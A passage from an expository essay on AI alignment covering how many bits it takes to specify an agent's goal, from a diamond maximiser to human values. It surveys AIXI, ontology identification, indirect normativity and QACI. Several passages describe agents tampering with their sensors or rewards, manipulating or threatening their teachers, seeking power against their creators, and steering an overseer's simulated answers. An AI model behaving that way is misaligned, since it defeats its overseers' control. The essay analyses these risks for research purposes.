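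The designer does know what the agent's inputs mean, and can define a goal in terms of them. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for every webcam frame in which an image-recognition program finds a diamond. A screen in front of the webcam is much easier to make than a tonne of diamond, and it earns the same reward. According to Arbital, such an agent would build a machine that takes control of the webcam and shows it pictures of diamonds.

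Having people hand out the rewards leads to a similar problem. In 2003 Hutter wrote that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten its human teachers. He also thought that AIXI might tamper with its reward input directly, but would probably resist doing so because tampering was unlikely to help it survive in the long run. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) is less optimistic, saying that AIXI would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose to give.

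### Other utility functions for AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter therefore replace the sum of rewards with a more general utility function, which assigns a number to the agent's whole history of actions and inputs. They prove that a best policy exists if the function is continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make arbitrarily little difference. In their example of what can go wrong without continuity, an agent may press a button once and receives 1 − 1/t for pressing it in cycle t. The agent should press it eventually, but waiting one more cycle is always better, so there is no best policy. Continuity also rules out the long-run average considered earlier as a way to total diamond over time, because that average depends entirely on the distant future.

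Some of AIXI's programs predict inputs for a while and then print nothing more, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. The usual interpretation is that the agent dies when the inputs stop. Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating the missing output as ignorance about what comes next, and show how to score a policy by the worst possible continuation.

The choice of rule can change what the agent does. In another of their examples, a safe action earns 1, while a risky action earns 2 but has an even chance of ending the sequence before the agent receives anything. A reward in cycle t is multiplied by 2^−t. If rewards after the end count as zero, the always-safe policy is worth 1 and the always-risky policy is worth 2/3. Under the worst-case rule, the missing rewards are all 1, the lowest reward available, so the agent prefers the risky policy, which is now worth 4/3. Neither rule looks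 right for the diamond goal, because diamonds that the agent has already made still exist after its inputs stop, but a function of its inputs cannot count them.

These utility functions also depend only on actions and inputs, so pictures of diamond satisfy them as well as real diamond does. An earlier paper on AIXI-like agents, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), makes the same kind of assumption and calls it perhaps the paper's most philosophically questionable assumption.

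*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) removes the restriction. It defines utility on the history h of actions and observations together with the history z of a model's internal states, and then averages over the possible internal histories:

u(h) = the sum over z of P(z | h) × u(h, z).

Suppose the webcam shows a one-kilogram diamond, and the model assigns a probability of 0.2 that the diamond is real and 0.8 that it is an image on a screen. The expected amount of diamond is then 0.2 kilograms. If the agent put up the screen, it knows that the image is fake and gains nothing. The formula solves the problem of pictures if the designer can write u(h, z), which requires knowing what the model's internal states represent.

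### AIXI-atomic

One way to guarantee this is to allow only hypotheses in a format the designer understands. Arbital explores the idea with an imaginary agent called AIXI-atomic, built by programmers who know about atoms but not about nuclei, as in 1900. The programmers have unlimited computing power and proceed as follows:

1. They allow only programs that simulate a universe of classical atoms, and they require all of these programs to use the same list of atoms and bonds. Classical physics gets some familiar phenomena wrong, such as the light from hot objects, so they add special rules to reproduce everything they have observed so far.
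2. They place the agent's computer inside each simulated universe and supply a fixed rule that converts the light reaching its webcam into predicted inputs. The agent therefore doesn't have to work out where it is.
3. They add the four-line test for carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. It runs on every hypothesis without changes, because the format is always the same.
4. The agent weights the universes by program length and discards those that contradict its inputs. It then takes the action with the most expected diamond over a finite period.

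This would work if the world consisted of classical atoms. The agent would not need to know the exact laws or the initial state in advance, and describing the goal would still take only 808 bits.

In our world, the agent eventually observes something that depends on nuclei, such as fast particles bouncing back from a thin sheet of gold. None of its hypotheses contains a nucleus, but some can still fit the data. One such hypothesis is a universe of atoms with a growing list of exceptions. Another is a universe of atoms containing an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam receives.

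A rough calculation shows why the computer hypothesis ends up with more weight than the plain atomic laws. Suppose that describing the computer adds 21,000 bits to those laws, 16,000 for the quantum physics it simulates and 5,000 for its construction. The computer hypothesis then starts with 2^−21,000 times the weight of the plain one. But each observation that the plain laws get wrong adds at least one bit to their list of exceptions, which at least halves their weight. After 21,000 such observations, the computer hypothesis has at least as much weight as the plain one, and after 100 more it has at least 2^100 times as much. A modern particle detector could supply that many observations quickly. A strict limit on running time could exclude the giant computer, but the agent would then be left with the list of exceptions and would predict new experiments badly.

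The diamond test reads the list of atoms in the outer universe, which supposedly contains the giant computer. Under this hypothesis, a real diamond is a pattern in the computer's memory, so it scores zero. The agent therefore tries to increase the amount of diamond outside the computer, in a universe that doesn't exist. According to Arbital, it is not obvious what behaviour would result. There is no reason to expect the agent to make real diamonds.

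### Believing in atoms and caring about atoms

It may seem that the agent merely has a false belief, which the programmers could correct by allowing hypotheses about quantum physics. This would change nothing unless they also changed the test. Compare two agents:

- The first gives zero probability to every universe without fundamental carbon atoms, meaning atoms that are not made of anything smaller.
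- The second gives such universes their proper probability, but its utility function returns the same constant c for all of them.

Let p be the second agent's probability that carbon atoms are fundamental, and let D(a) be the expected amount of diamond in those universes if it takes action a. The first agent ranks actions by D(a). The second ranks them by

p × D(a) + (1 − p) × c.

The last term is the same for every action, since no action can change whether atoms are fundamental. If p is greater than zero, multiplying D(a) by p does not change how the actions rank, so the two agents always make the same choices.

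Suppose the evidence has reduced p to one in a million and c is zero. Action A would make five tonnes of diamond if atoms are fundamental and none if they are not. Action B would make two tonnes if atoms are fundamental and would turn the Moon into diamond if they are not. The second agent values A at five millionths of a tonne and B at two millionths, so it chooses A, even though B would almost certainly produce far more of what its designers call diamond. More evidence for quantum physics lowers p but never reverses the choice.

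### One test for every world program

For a known world program w, the length of the goal is K(test for w | w). An agent that has to discover w needs something more general. It needs a program F that takes any world program the agent might come to believe and returns the right test for it. Running F on w is one way to produce the test for w, so for every such w,

K(test for w | w) ≤ K(F) + c,

where c is a constant. F must therefore be about as long as the test for the most difficult w, if not longer. The 5,000 bits for one convenient list of atoms is only a lower bound on F, up to the constant, and says nothing about how much longer F has to be. Writing a separate test for each case is out of the question, because there are 2^16,000 strings of 16,000 bits, and each of them is a possible program. AIXI-atomic got by with 808 bits because all its hypotheses had the same format, but none of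 them described our world.

F also depends on decisions that the original goal did not include. A designer who knows nothing about neutrons cannot say whether carbon-14 should count as carbon. It forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, which make it heavier. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, once people start describing persons in terms of brain regions and mental abilities. In a universe with nothing much like carbon, there may be no right answer about what should count as carbon.

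F could still be short. If a general method can translate a test for one model into a test for another, F only has to contain the first model, its test and the method. If we allow a generous 16,000 bits for the atomic model, 808 for the test and a few thousand for the method, the goal would take around 20,000 bits, whatever the true physics is.

### Translating a goal into a new model

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a method of this kind for models with a finite number of hidden states. Each action leads from one state to another with certain probabilities, and each state produces inputs with certain probabilities. The agent has a utility function for the states of an old model but now believes a new model.

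De Blanc's idea is to look for two translations, φ from new states to old ones and ψ from old states to new ones. Both can be uncertain, so φ may translate a new state as "old state 2 or old state 3, with equal probability". A good pair of translations lets each model stand in for the other:

- Translating a new state into the old model, taking an action there and translating the result back should give nearly the same probabilities as taking the action in the new model.
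- The same should hold with the two models exchanged.
- A state and its translation should lead to nearly the same inputs.

He measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. A program then adjusts φ and ψ step by step to minimize the total mismatch. The value of a new state is the average value of its translations under φ.

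His test case is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four places in a row. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between them. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The best result from ten runs of the program, each from a random starting point, translates the places like this:

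| Place in the new model | Place in the old model | Value for the goal "right end" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent goes to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. If the goal had been to stand at old place 2, the same translation would give new place 2 a value of 1 and the middle of the corridor about 0.5. These values are a reasonable compromise, although nobody chose them.

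The method keeps F short because it is the same for every pair of models, and its designer does not have to understand the new model. Its main practical limit is computation, since a world described by 300 yes-or-no facts has 2^300 states, and a translation between two such models is a table with 2^600 entries. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is intractable for large models. The method also doesn't cover continuous models, a change of sensors, or time steps of different sizes.

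Unlimited computing power would remove the first of these limits, but not the deeper difficulty that the method compares whole states by how they change and what the agent sees, and does not represent objects such as atoms. This is enough in the corridor, because both models have a right end that the agent can recognise. Atoms and quantum fields have much less in common, and de Blanc's example gives little evidence that the best translation between them would match each carbon atom to a nucleus with six protons. If swapping two features of the old model left all its predictions the same, the method could not determine which of the two the goal was about.

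### Hypotheses written in a readable language

A designer could make the agent state its hypotheses in a language that shows causes and categories, instead of translating the goal afterwards. Arbital calls this a transparent prior. Its simplest example is a dynamic Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects, repeated for each moment in time. A program can look up the cause of a picture of a diamond in such a network, but not in an arbitrary program. A richer language might also contain objects and categories. The hope is that the simplest accurate description of the world in this language would already include a category for diamond.

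Such a language can be powerful enough to express every computable sequence of inputs, but then a network can also describe a computer that runs an unreadable program, and that program can do the predicting. By the same argument as in the invariance theorem, describing the computer adds only a fixed number of bits. If it adds 5,000, the agent will prefer the unreadable description of the world unless the readable one is less than 5,000 bits longer than the shortest unreadable one. AIXI-atomic's giant computer is an example of this failure, since lists of atoms were a readable language that did not suit the world.

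The choice of language can also affect how well the agent predicts and acts. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* gives two examples of reference machines that make AIXI misbehave drastically, although Hutter wrote that AIXI depends only slightly on the reference machine. AIXI can score close to the minimum on a standard measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments, if the measure uses a different machine from AIXI's. So a language that makes diamond easy to find could still make the agent incompetent.

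Even in a good language, the agent has to find out which category is diamond. Arbital suggests describing diamond's structure, for instance as things made of six of one kind of particle, six of another and six of a third, each bound to four similar things in a tetrahedron. This description takes one sentence, and a program could search for matches again whenever the agent's model changed. But it fits only carbon-12. About 1.1% of natural carbon atoms are carbon-13, which has seven neutrons, and each would also disqualify its four neighbours, so the program would count about 5% too few atoms in a natural diamond.

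Arbital also suggests defining diamonds as whatever causes a labelled set of pictures of diamonds. The causes of a picture include the diamond, the lamp and the photographer, so the agent would need a way to choose among them, perhaps by asking its programmers. Arbital credits Christiano with the objection that a distant superintelligence could run many simulations of agents that receive the same pictures. An agent that knew this might conclude that the most probable cause of its own pictures is a simulation, and the superintelligence could then influence what the agent takes diamond to be.

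### Goals about computations

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Vanessa Kosoy and Appel instead let the basic kinds of physical thing vary between hypotheses. Each hypothesis covers the results of computations as well as the state of the physical world. An operation called the bridge transform then determines, roughly, which computations that world carries out. For example, a world containing a calculator that displays the product of two large numbers carries out the multiplication, because the calculator would look different if the product were different, whereas a rock would look the same whatever the product was.

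This comparison requires the agent to treat the result of a computation as uncertain. The method fails with ordinary probabilities because a result such as 2 + 2 = 4 is certain, so every world appears to be computing it. Infra-Bayesian agents use sets of probability distributions instead of a single one, and can therefore leave some questions without a definite probability.

The same computation can run on atoms, quantum fields or something nobody has thought of. A goal about which computations run, and with what results, therefore means the same thing whatever the laws of physics turn out to be, and F no longer needs a separate treatment for each kind of world. This works well for goals about programs, and perhaps about minds, but badly for diamond, which is a material, not a computation. To use the theory, a designer would need a computation that takes place wherever there is diamond and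 nowhere else, and it is hard to see what that would be.

The theory also restricts which goals an agent can have. Under its monotonicity principle, an agent can never prefer that a computation not run, but people strongly prefer that some computations not run, such as a simulation of somebody in agony. In a review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* a year later, one of its authors called this apparent conflict the strongest objection to the theory and said that every known solution required accepting something philosophically strange. The author had made little progress on the theory's open problems that year but had found no new problems, and still considered the theory the best guess about how an agent should reason as part of the physical world.

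### How much known physics settles

A natural objection is that physics is better understood now than it was in 1900. The programmers of 1900 were wrong about phenomena at ordinary energies, while the known gaps today concern things like dark matter and the inside of black holes. If Carroll is right that the known laws cover everyday matter, no future discovery will change which lumps of carbon are diamond. A designer could write AIXI-atomic's hypotheses in terms of quantum fields and define carbon by its six protons.

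This reply is convincing as an answer to what the word "diamond" means. It is less convincing as a design for an agent that tries to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, because such an agent has good reasons to investigate dark matter and black holes. If it finds something there that the known fields cannot produce, the same calculation applies as before, and after enough failed predictions its best hypothesis could be a giant computer made of known fields that simulates the true physics. The agent would then lose interest in all real diamonds, including ordinary ones on Earth that the known laws describe well. Arbital points out that people have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and argues that a designer who relies on having the final laws should at least mark this clearly as an assumption.

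Knowing the laws of physics also does not settle where to find diamond in the agent's own model. A realistic agent would switch between levels of detail as needed rather than track every atom, thinking about wings when it designs an aeroplane and about atoms when it does chemistry. According to Arbital, such an agent would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamond long before it discovered new physics. A test written for the old representation could then fail even though the laws of physics had stayed the same.

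One commenter on Arbital's page argued that the whole problem comes from the choice of example. Because diamond is so easy to define, people are tempted to write out a model of the world and point to the diamond in it. The commenter thought this approach would clearly fail for real goals, and almost as clearly for diamond. They argued that an agent could instead learn what a word refers to from its perceptions, and its idea of the referent would adjust automatically as its beliefs about physics changed. The commenter still thought that getting agents to care about things in the outside world was a real problem.

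This is a good argument against hand-written tests. But an agent that learns its concept of diamond from examples receives those examples as inputs, and a concept that covers both diamonds and convincing pictures of diamonds may fit them just as well as the intended one.

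## Goals without a short test: human values and pointing at people in the simulation

Chemists agree closely enough on what diamond is that a test for it fits into about 5,000 bits, but nobody has written a comparable test for a good future. The philosopher William Frankena listed things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, justice, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. To turn this list into code, a programmer would have to define each item precisely enough that a powerful agent searching for loopholes wouldn't find any, and specify trade-offs such as how much pleasure a given amount of freedom is worth.

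The complexity of value is the thesis that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, which means that no short program can specify them. In Yudkowsky's terms, a few simple rules cannot summarise them. The thesis applies to goals that designers write out in full before they switch the agent on. It leaves open whether a short program could tell an agent to find out what people want.

### Why the test might be long

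The items on Frankena's list don't seem to reduce to one another. An agent that values only happiness might give people some freedom, because free people tend to be happier. With more power, it could get more happiness by filling the universe with brains fixed at maximum happiness. Suppose its designers try to explain which happiness is worthwhile. The agent first proposes huge numbers of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. When the designers object, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a convincing simulation. The designers reply that friendships should be with real people, and then have to define a good friendship. Each answer adds bits to the goal's description because it doesn't follow from the earlier ones.

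Another argument relies on counting. If a full definition of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes, a much shorter one would be a remarkable piece of luck, because fewer than one in 10^23 strings of that length have a description of 990 bytes or less. But this applies to random strings, and human values were not chosen at random. In an online discussion, one participant pointed out that much of mathematics consists of simple things and asked why minds should be different. A defender of the thesis had argued that nobody built the brain around an explicit goal, and that a simple summary of all the data it holds would be as surprising as finding all the air in a room in one corner.

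Reasoning about facts does seem to have a short core. Natural selection shaped people to find fruit and avoid snakes, and the same abilities later let them work out general relativity. This makes sense if good reasoning is mostly a preference for simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. If values had a similar core, an agent that learned to behave well in a few kinds of situation would probably behave well in other kinds too.

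A recent online essay makes a related comparison between being smart and being good. An instruction to search for the action with the best result takes 104 bits in Python. Its author describes having a mess of conflicting drives and would be shocked if they fitted into a handful of pages (five pages hold 80,000 bits, at 16,000 bits per page). This judgment comes from introspection, not measurement, and Chaitin's theorem makes it unlikely that anyone will prove it.

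### The case for simpler values

Much of the complexity in a brain may have nothing to do with values. Some people with Tourette's syndrome swear at random, and some people become addicted to gambling very easily. Describing either tendency exactly would take many bits, but people who reflected on what they really want would probably not include either one. Yudkowsky also mentions that perhaps only a manageable subset of values matters morally.

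The failure to find a simple goal is weak evidence that none exists, because people have examined only a tiny fraction of the 2^5,000 strings as long as the diamond test. Even a machine that only makes cheeseburgers seems to need a lot of knowledge about people, since its owner doesn't want it to kill the neighbour's dog for meat. To avoid this, one participant in the online discussion suggested a utility function that assigns a negative value to anything consequential that crosses a boundary around the machine, except a cheeseburger. That rule is far shorter than a theory of human wishes, although "consequential" still needs a definition.

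The simple principles people have proposed are less encouraging. Jeremy Bentham tried to reduce all value to pleasure, and Schmidhuber tried to reduce it to better compression of what one perceives. A powerful agent that maximised either one would have no reason to preserve most of the things on Frankena's list. A long test therefore seems much more likely than a short one, though this doesn't settle how long it would be.

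### Estimates of the length

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and takes 2 bits to record, so the whole genome takes 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. One online commenter estimated that it compresses to about 70 megabytes. Any values that people are born with have to come through the genome, so its length is an upper limit on how long a description of those values needs to be, for a machine that can work out how DNA grows into a person.

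That condition caused an argument among readers of *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design*, an essay that compares the genome's size with that of Microsoft Word. Some objected that DNA needs cells to interpret it, while Word needs a processor, so the two sizes refer to different machines. By the invariance theorem, the correction is the length of an interpreter, which for DNA might include the laws of physics and a description of a fertilised egg. Another commenter suggested that growth itself adds complexity, as when a video game generates a landscape from a short seed. The reply was that growth doesn't remove the need to search for a useful design, since somebody who wants a particular structure that takes 100 bits to specify would have to try about 2^100 seeds to find it.

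The ceiling also leaves out everything people learn. The genome may contain fairly simple generators that turn a lifetime of experience into an adult's values. An AI with the same generators and similar experience could then arrive at similar values. However, people in the Stone Age had nearly the same genes as people today, but many of their values were different, so the description has to include the experience.

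Dearnaley's *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* gives a rough estimate, including learned knowledge, of how much information about people an AI would need before we could trust it to cure cancer without killing or badly harming anyone. The low estimate is roughly 100 megabytes. It is based on zookeepers, who can look after an unfamiliar animal with the help of perhaps ten large books on zookeeping and ten on veterinary medicine. A similar guess for parenting gives the same figure. The high estimate is between 100 gigabytes and a terabyte, based on 100 large books on each of 100 subjects, such as medicine, sociology and ecology.

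| What the description contains | Length in bits |
|---|---|
| Geometric test for diamond | about 5,000 |
| Books on caring for people, for an AI that already has a language model | about 8 × 10^8 |
| The human genome | 6.2 × 10^9 |
| Genomes of people and crops, with basic biochemistry and climate data | about 8 × 10^10 |
| Ten thousand textbooks | 8 × 10^11 to 8 × 10^12 |

The textbooks take far more bits than the genome but need less running time. A simulation that started from the genome could eventually reproduce everything in them, but a machine would have to simulate whole societies and study them to learn their values, while an AI only has to read the textbooks. The low figure is a conditional complexity, because it doesn't count the great deal of knowledge about people that the language model already supplies. A commenter on the essay thought that complexity relative to the internet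 was much lower and more relevant.

The number of bits matters more if every bit is essential. Yudkowsky compares values to a phone number, where dialling nine out of ten digits correctly doesn't reach somebody who is 90% similar to your friend. He gives the example of a future that preserves every human value except novelty, which might consist of people replaying one perfect experience forever.

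Dearnaley doubts that all the bits are equally important, because practical subjects have a small core of essentials and a lot of detail. A doctor who thinks strychnine cures colds is dangerous even if everything else in the textbook is right, but most textbook errors are less serious. Dearnaley imagines humans finding the remains of an extinct alien civilisation, with its libraries and internet, and trying to raise a new generation of aliens. The first attempt might go badly, but the books would help, and the children would complain as soon as they could talk.

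This argument is persuasive for a carer who listens to complaints and can correct mistakes. It is weaker for an agent that maximises a fixed utility function, because the agent searches for the highest-scoring outcomes, which are often ones where the function is wrong.

### Why the Earth takes more bits than the universe

These estimates assume that somebody writes the values down, but the world program already produces people. Its laws take about 16,000 bits, which is far less than the lowest estimate for human values, and its output contains every human brain. If a short program could find the right place in that output, values would have a short description after all:

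K(values) ≤ K(world program) + K(address) + K(reader) + c.

The reader is a program that takes whatever is at the address and returns the values it finds there.

The first difficulty is specifying where something is in the simulation. The Earth can have a higher Kolmogorov complexity than the universe that contains it, because its program also has to specify which planet to print. Similarly, a small piece of the Mandelbrot set can have a higher complexity than the whole set.

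In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, Hutter counts the information needed to locate the observer when he compares theories of everything. A complete theory consists of a program that computes the universe and a second program that extracts what the observer perceives. He adds their lengths and prefers the theory with the smallest total. One of his examples is a young child who believes it is the centre of the world, so its theory doesn't need to specify where it is. Once the child learns about other people, its theory explains much more but also has to specify which person the child is, which takes 33 bits among eight billion people.

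We can work out a more precise address by assuming the world program's output has one coordinate for time and three for space. A Planck-sized cell is a cube whose sides are one Planck length, the distance light travels in a Planck time.

| Part of the address | Number of possibilities | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Time, to the nearest Planck time | 8 × 10^60 | 203 |
| Place, to the nearest Planck-sized cell in the observable universe | about 8 × 10^184 | 615 |
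| Time, to the nearest second | about 4 × 10^17 | 59 |
| Place, to the nearest cubic metre | about 4 × 10^80 | 268 |

The first two rows add up to 818 bits, almost exactly the length of the four-line diamond test. That is far more precision than we need to find a person. An address to the nearest second and cubic metre is enough, and it takes 327 bits. If the universe extends beyond the part we can observe, the address grows by 3 bits each time the width of the simulated region doubles.

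Numbering the people would be shorter still. With 10^22 stars, eight planets for each and ten billion people on the right planet, picking out one person takes about 110 bits. But the program would then have to recognise stars, planets and people, and the code for that would almost certainly take more than the 217 bits that numbering saves.

### Finding the right branch

These addresses are enough if the world has a single history and the program computes it. If the program computes every quantum branch, the address also has to specify which one. For this exact Earth, that could take the 10^51 bits estimated earlier for its random outcomes, which makes the length of the coordinates negligible.

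Not all of those outcomes affect human values. Whether a particular atom in a rock decayed last year makes no difference to what people want, so the address only has to pick out a group of branches that contain suitable people. Nobody knows how many bits this takes, but it could be a very large number, because random events help determine which mutations occur, which species survive and which people are born.

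A goal that accepts any sufficiently humanlike species needs a shorter address. Defenders of the complexity thesis accept that a simple Turing machine, with perhaps 100 states, might pick out human values by rerunning evolution and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until it found one similar to humanity. The table of rules for such a machine takes only about 1,730 bits. The defenders don't count it as a practical exception to the thesis, because the computation would be impossibly long and, if simulated minds can suffer, running it would be an atrocity.

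The program could also search its output for the contents of a file that exists on Earth, such as a copy of an encyclopedia. A random-looking file of n bits turns up by chance about once in every 2^n places, so the file has to be at least as long as the address it replaces. This makes the goal longer, but it is more practical because anyone can download an encyclopedia and nobody knows the coordinates of London in the output of a world program.

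### What to read at the address

An address can locate a brain in the simulation, but it doesn't specify which function of that brain is its values. The world program provides the brain as roughly 10^26 atoms, which the reader has to turn into a ranking of outcomes. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour is compatible with many different reward functions. The brain's structure contains more information than behaviour, but the reader still needs a rule for deciding whether a craving to gamble is a value or a malfunction. Writing down enough such rules might take as many bits as writing down the values themselves.

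In another online debate, someone tried to avoid this problem by proposing to ask a superintelligence. They claimed that the concept of an agent is simple because a short program could simulate a universe until an AI filled it, and then ask the AI which things are agents. A critic answered that this argument would make almost every concept simple. The program has to include the question in the AI's own language and a way to recognise the answer. An AI that had a universe to itself might not have a language, and it might not cooperate.

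Asking a human is more promising, because people already have languages and often cooperate. A reader that shows a simulated person a question and records the answer could be quite short. But the answer would reflect that person's circumstances and errors. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* worried that people's moral views depend heavily on the status games they are playing, and that some of these games make people want to protect their views from further reflection. The result could therefore depend heavily on who is asked and when.

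### Indirect normativity

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, developed this approach into a precise goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used "indirect normativity" for the idea of specifying a process that determines what is valuable, instead of specifying the values. Christiano's version has roughly three parts:

1. A mathematical description of a particular human brain, which determines what that person would do in any situation.
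2. A hypothetical environment in which the person has access to enormous computing power and plenty of time to think.
3. A rule that the agent's utility is whatever the person eventually decides it should be.

This can be much easier to define than to compute. The agent only has to form beliefs about what the hypothetical process would output, not run it. It can form those beliefs partly by watching real people and asking them questions. Because the goal refers to the result of a long period of thought, it also doesn't fix today's values permanently. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* considers this an advantage of teaching an AI good methods in ethics, since people revise their values when they meet new evidence and ideas.

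The brain would probably be the longest part to write out. Storing one byte for each of its synapses (the connections between brain cells), of which there are about 10^14, would take 8 × 10^14 bits, a hundred times the highest estimate for a library of textbooks. A shorter text could define the brain indirectly, such as by describing it as the simplest model that fits a large set of recordings of the person. This definition would have the same problem as AIXI's hypotheses, because the simplest model that fits the recordings might not work like a brain.

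Readers of the proposal found other difficulties. The person has to be intelligent enough to use the resources well, and nobody knows how intelligent that is. If predicting the outcome well requires a lot of computation, the agent might turn the universe into computers just to find out what its goal is. If the simulated person tried to predict what the agent would do, the agent might steer that person towards a goal that is easy to satisfy. One suggested defence is to cut off all input to the hypothetical environment until the person knows how to let some in safely.

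Another reader saw no point in inventing a large number of simulated researchers to solve a problem that real people could work on now. That objection is fair if people have time to solve the problem first. Christiano described the proposal as the first precise goal he knew of that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences if an agent pursued it without restrictions, but he didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

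### QACI

Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, describe a scheme that points to files on a computer instead of a brain. QACI stands for "question-answer counterfactual interval". Somebody on Earth receives one file, the question, and later saves another, the answer. The goal then refers to the answer that this person would have saved if the question had been different. In outline, the definition works like this:

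1. Consider all the universes that a universal quantum computer can generate, and give simpler ones more weight.
2. Look in each universe for the question file and for two very large observation files, one from before the question and one from after it. These might include a copy of Wikipedia, a language model and the AI's own code.
3. Replace the question with another text of the same length, such as a request for a good way to score the AI's actions. Run the world forward from there and find the answer file.
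4. Interpret the answer as a mathematical formula that gives a score to each possible action. Combine the scores from all the candidate locations. The AI then tries to find an action with a high score.

To find a file in a world, the definition uses two programs. One splits the state of the world into the file and everything else, and the other puts a file back. Longer and slower programs get less weight, but there is no penalty for the size of "everything else", which is nearly the entire universe. Several searches can share information. For example, once a program specifies how to read the memory of a particular laptop, each file only needs a date and a position in that memory. For a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory and a date within one year, to the nearest second, the date and position together take about 60 bits.

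The scheme doesn't have to identify which function of a brain is its values, because a person answers in writing. The answer can also be a formula that depends on how hypothetical versions of the same person would answer further questions, so the person doesn't have to solve ethics in one sitting. As in Christiano's proposal, the AI makes its best guesses about the result of the definition without ever running it.

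A lot can go wrong with the pointing. *A rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, an earlier version, predicts that a program that extracts the file from one world will return garbage in the great majority of others. The hope is that the cases where it works outweigh the noise. A more serious danger is that someone elsewhere in the space of universes creates copies of the files, and the definition takes its answer from them instead. Leake and Persson try to prevent this by preferring the matches closest in time and by requiring a signature on the answer that takes too much computation for the AI to produce. They don't prove that either measure is sufficient, and they leave several parts of the definition unfinished.

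The complete mathematical text might fill five or six pages, or about 100,000 bits. A gigabyte of observations adds 8 billion bits, which is more than the genome, but those bits only help to find the person who answers and don't describe what people value.

### A lower bound, with strong assumptions

All these descriptions give upper bounds on the length of a goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a lower bound, but not on K. In their model, a designer's true reward function r* scores outcomes between −1 and 1. The designer sends a message about r*, from which the agent constructs a proxy r̂. The agent knows its environment perfectly and chooses the policy that maximises r̂. The mutual information I(r*; r̂) is the average number of bits that the proxy carries about the true reward. A message of fixed length must contain at least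 that many bits.

To define a catastrophe, they compare two ignorant agents. The first is like a robot with an untrained neural network, which falls over and does neither good nor harm. The second is extremely capable but maximises a reward function chosen without any knowledge of what the designer wants. It would rearrange the world for an arbitrary purpose, so they expect its results to be far worse. A catastrophe is an average result below some threshold V between these two levels. The theorem says that an agent can avoid catastrophe only if

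I(r*; r̂) ≥ D / p.

Here p measures how reachable outcomes are. Each outcome has a probability that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over environments, and p is the highest of these averages. In typical cases D is about V times the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. Dividing D by p accounts for most safe outcomes being out of reach, which means the message has to cover many alternatives. If V is 0.5, identifying a safe outcome takes 1,000 bits and p is one in a million, then D is about 500 bits and the message needs about 500 million.

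The result depends on the assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent and have the same distribution. Knowing that one future is good then gives no information about a future that differs from it by a single atom. Such a reward function is essentially a table of random numbers, so it almost certainly has no short description. The theorem can't settle whether human values are complex, because it assumes an extreme form of complexity. It also doesn't apply to the diamond goal, where similar worlds contain similar amounts of diamond and 5,000 bits are enough to describe the entire test.

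A second theorem allows some generalisation: outcomes are divided into groups, and every outcome in a group has the same reward, while rewards for different groups are independent. The bound has the same form, but p now refers to reaching at least one outcome in a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this would help little, because similar outcomes should be about equally reachable. That is reasonable for small groups. But for a group as broad as "the patient recovers", a capable agent might find at least one outcome it could reach in almost every environment, which would make p close to 1 and the bound much smaller.

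Indirect goals also fall outside the theorem, which assumes that the set of results the agent can reach is independent of the true reward, and that the proxy carries no information about the environment except through the true reward. When the people who hold the values are part of the environment, the agent can learn the values from them. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the agent keep learning from the designer and the environment to reduce the danger. They also show that even a very short message can help if the agent's capabilities are suitably limited, because the agent then stays close to behaviour that was harmless to begin with.

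### From diamond to human values

Suppose a robotic arm can build a correct diamond maximiser by following a string of instructions s. One question posed online is how many more bits it would take to build an agent aligned with human values. If s′ is the string of instructions for building the aligned agent, the answer is K(s′|s).

According to one reply, this depends on how the first agent works. If the agent is a 22,000-bit program with a separate 5,000-bit diamond test, specifying the test's position and length takes 28 bits. The only other bits needed are those for a replacement test. A design that mixes the goal with everything else, such as a trained network, may have no separate test to cut out, and the new instructions could share much less with the old ones.

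The string s already contains a lot that the new agent needs. It includes methods for learning physics, searching for plans and keeping a goal through self-modification. It also has to include some solution to the ontology identification problem, though perhaps one that works only for materials. If we assume that the goal is easy to replace and that these methods carry over, the estimates give the following totals:

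| How the new agent gets its goal | Extra bits, given s |
|---|---|
| Values written out at textbook length | about 10^9 to 10^13 |
| A QACI-style definition that finds people by a gigabyte of files | about 8 × 10^9 |
| The same definition with coordinates instead of files | about 100,000, plus the quantum branch |

A diamond maximiser that had run for a while would probably have learned a lot about people, since they might get in its way. Knowing this would make the new goal's description shorter, but s doesn't include this knowledge.

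The last row is the most attractive if the branch takes few bits to specify. Leaving the branch aside, the description is 100,000 bits long, or only about 12 kilobytes. Finding it by trial and error would mean going through up to 2^100,000 texts, and recognising the right one would require a test for human values.

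## Replacing the simulation with a learned model

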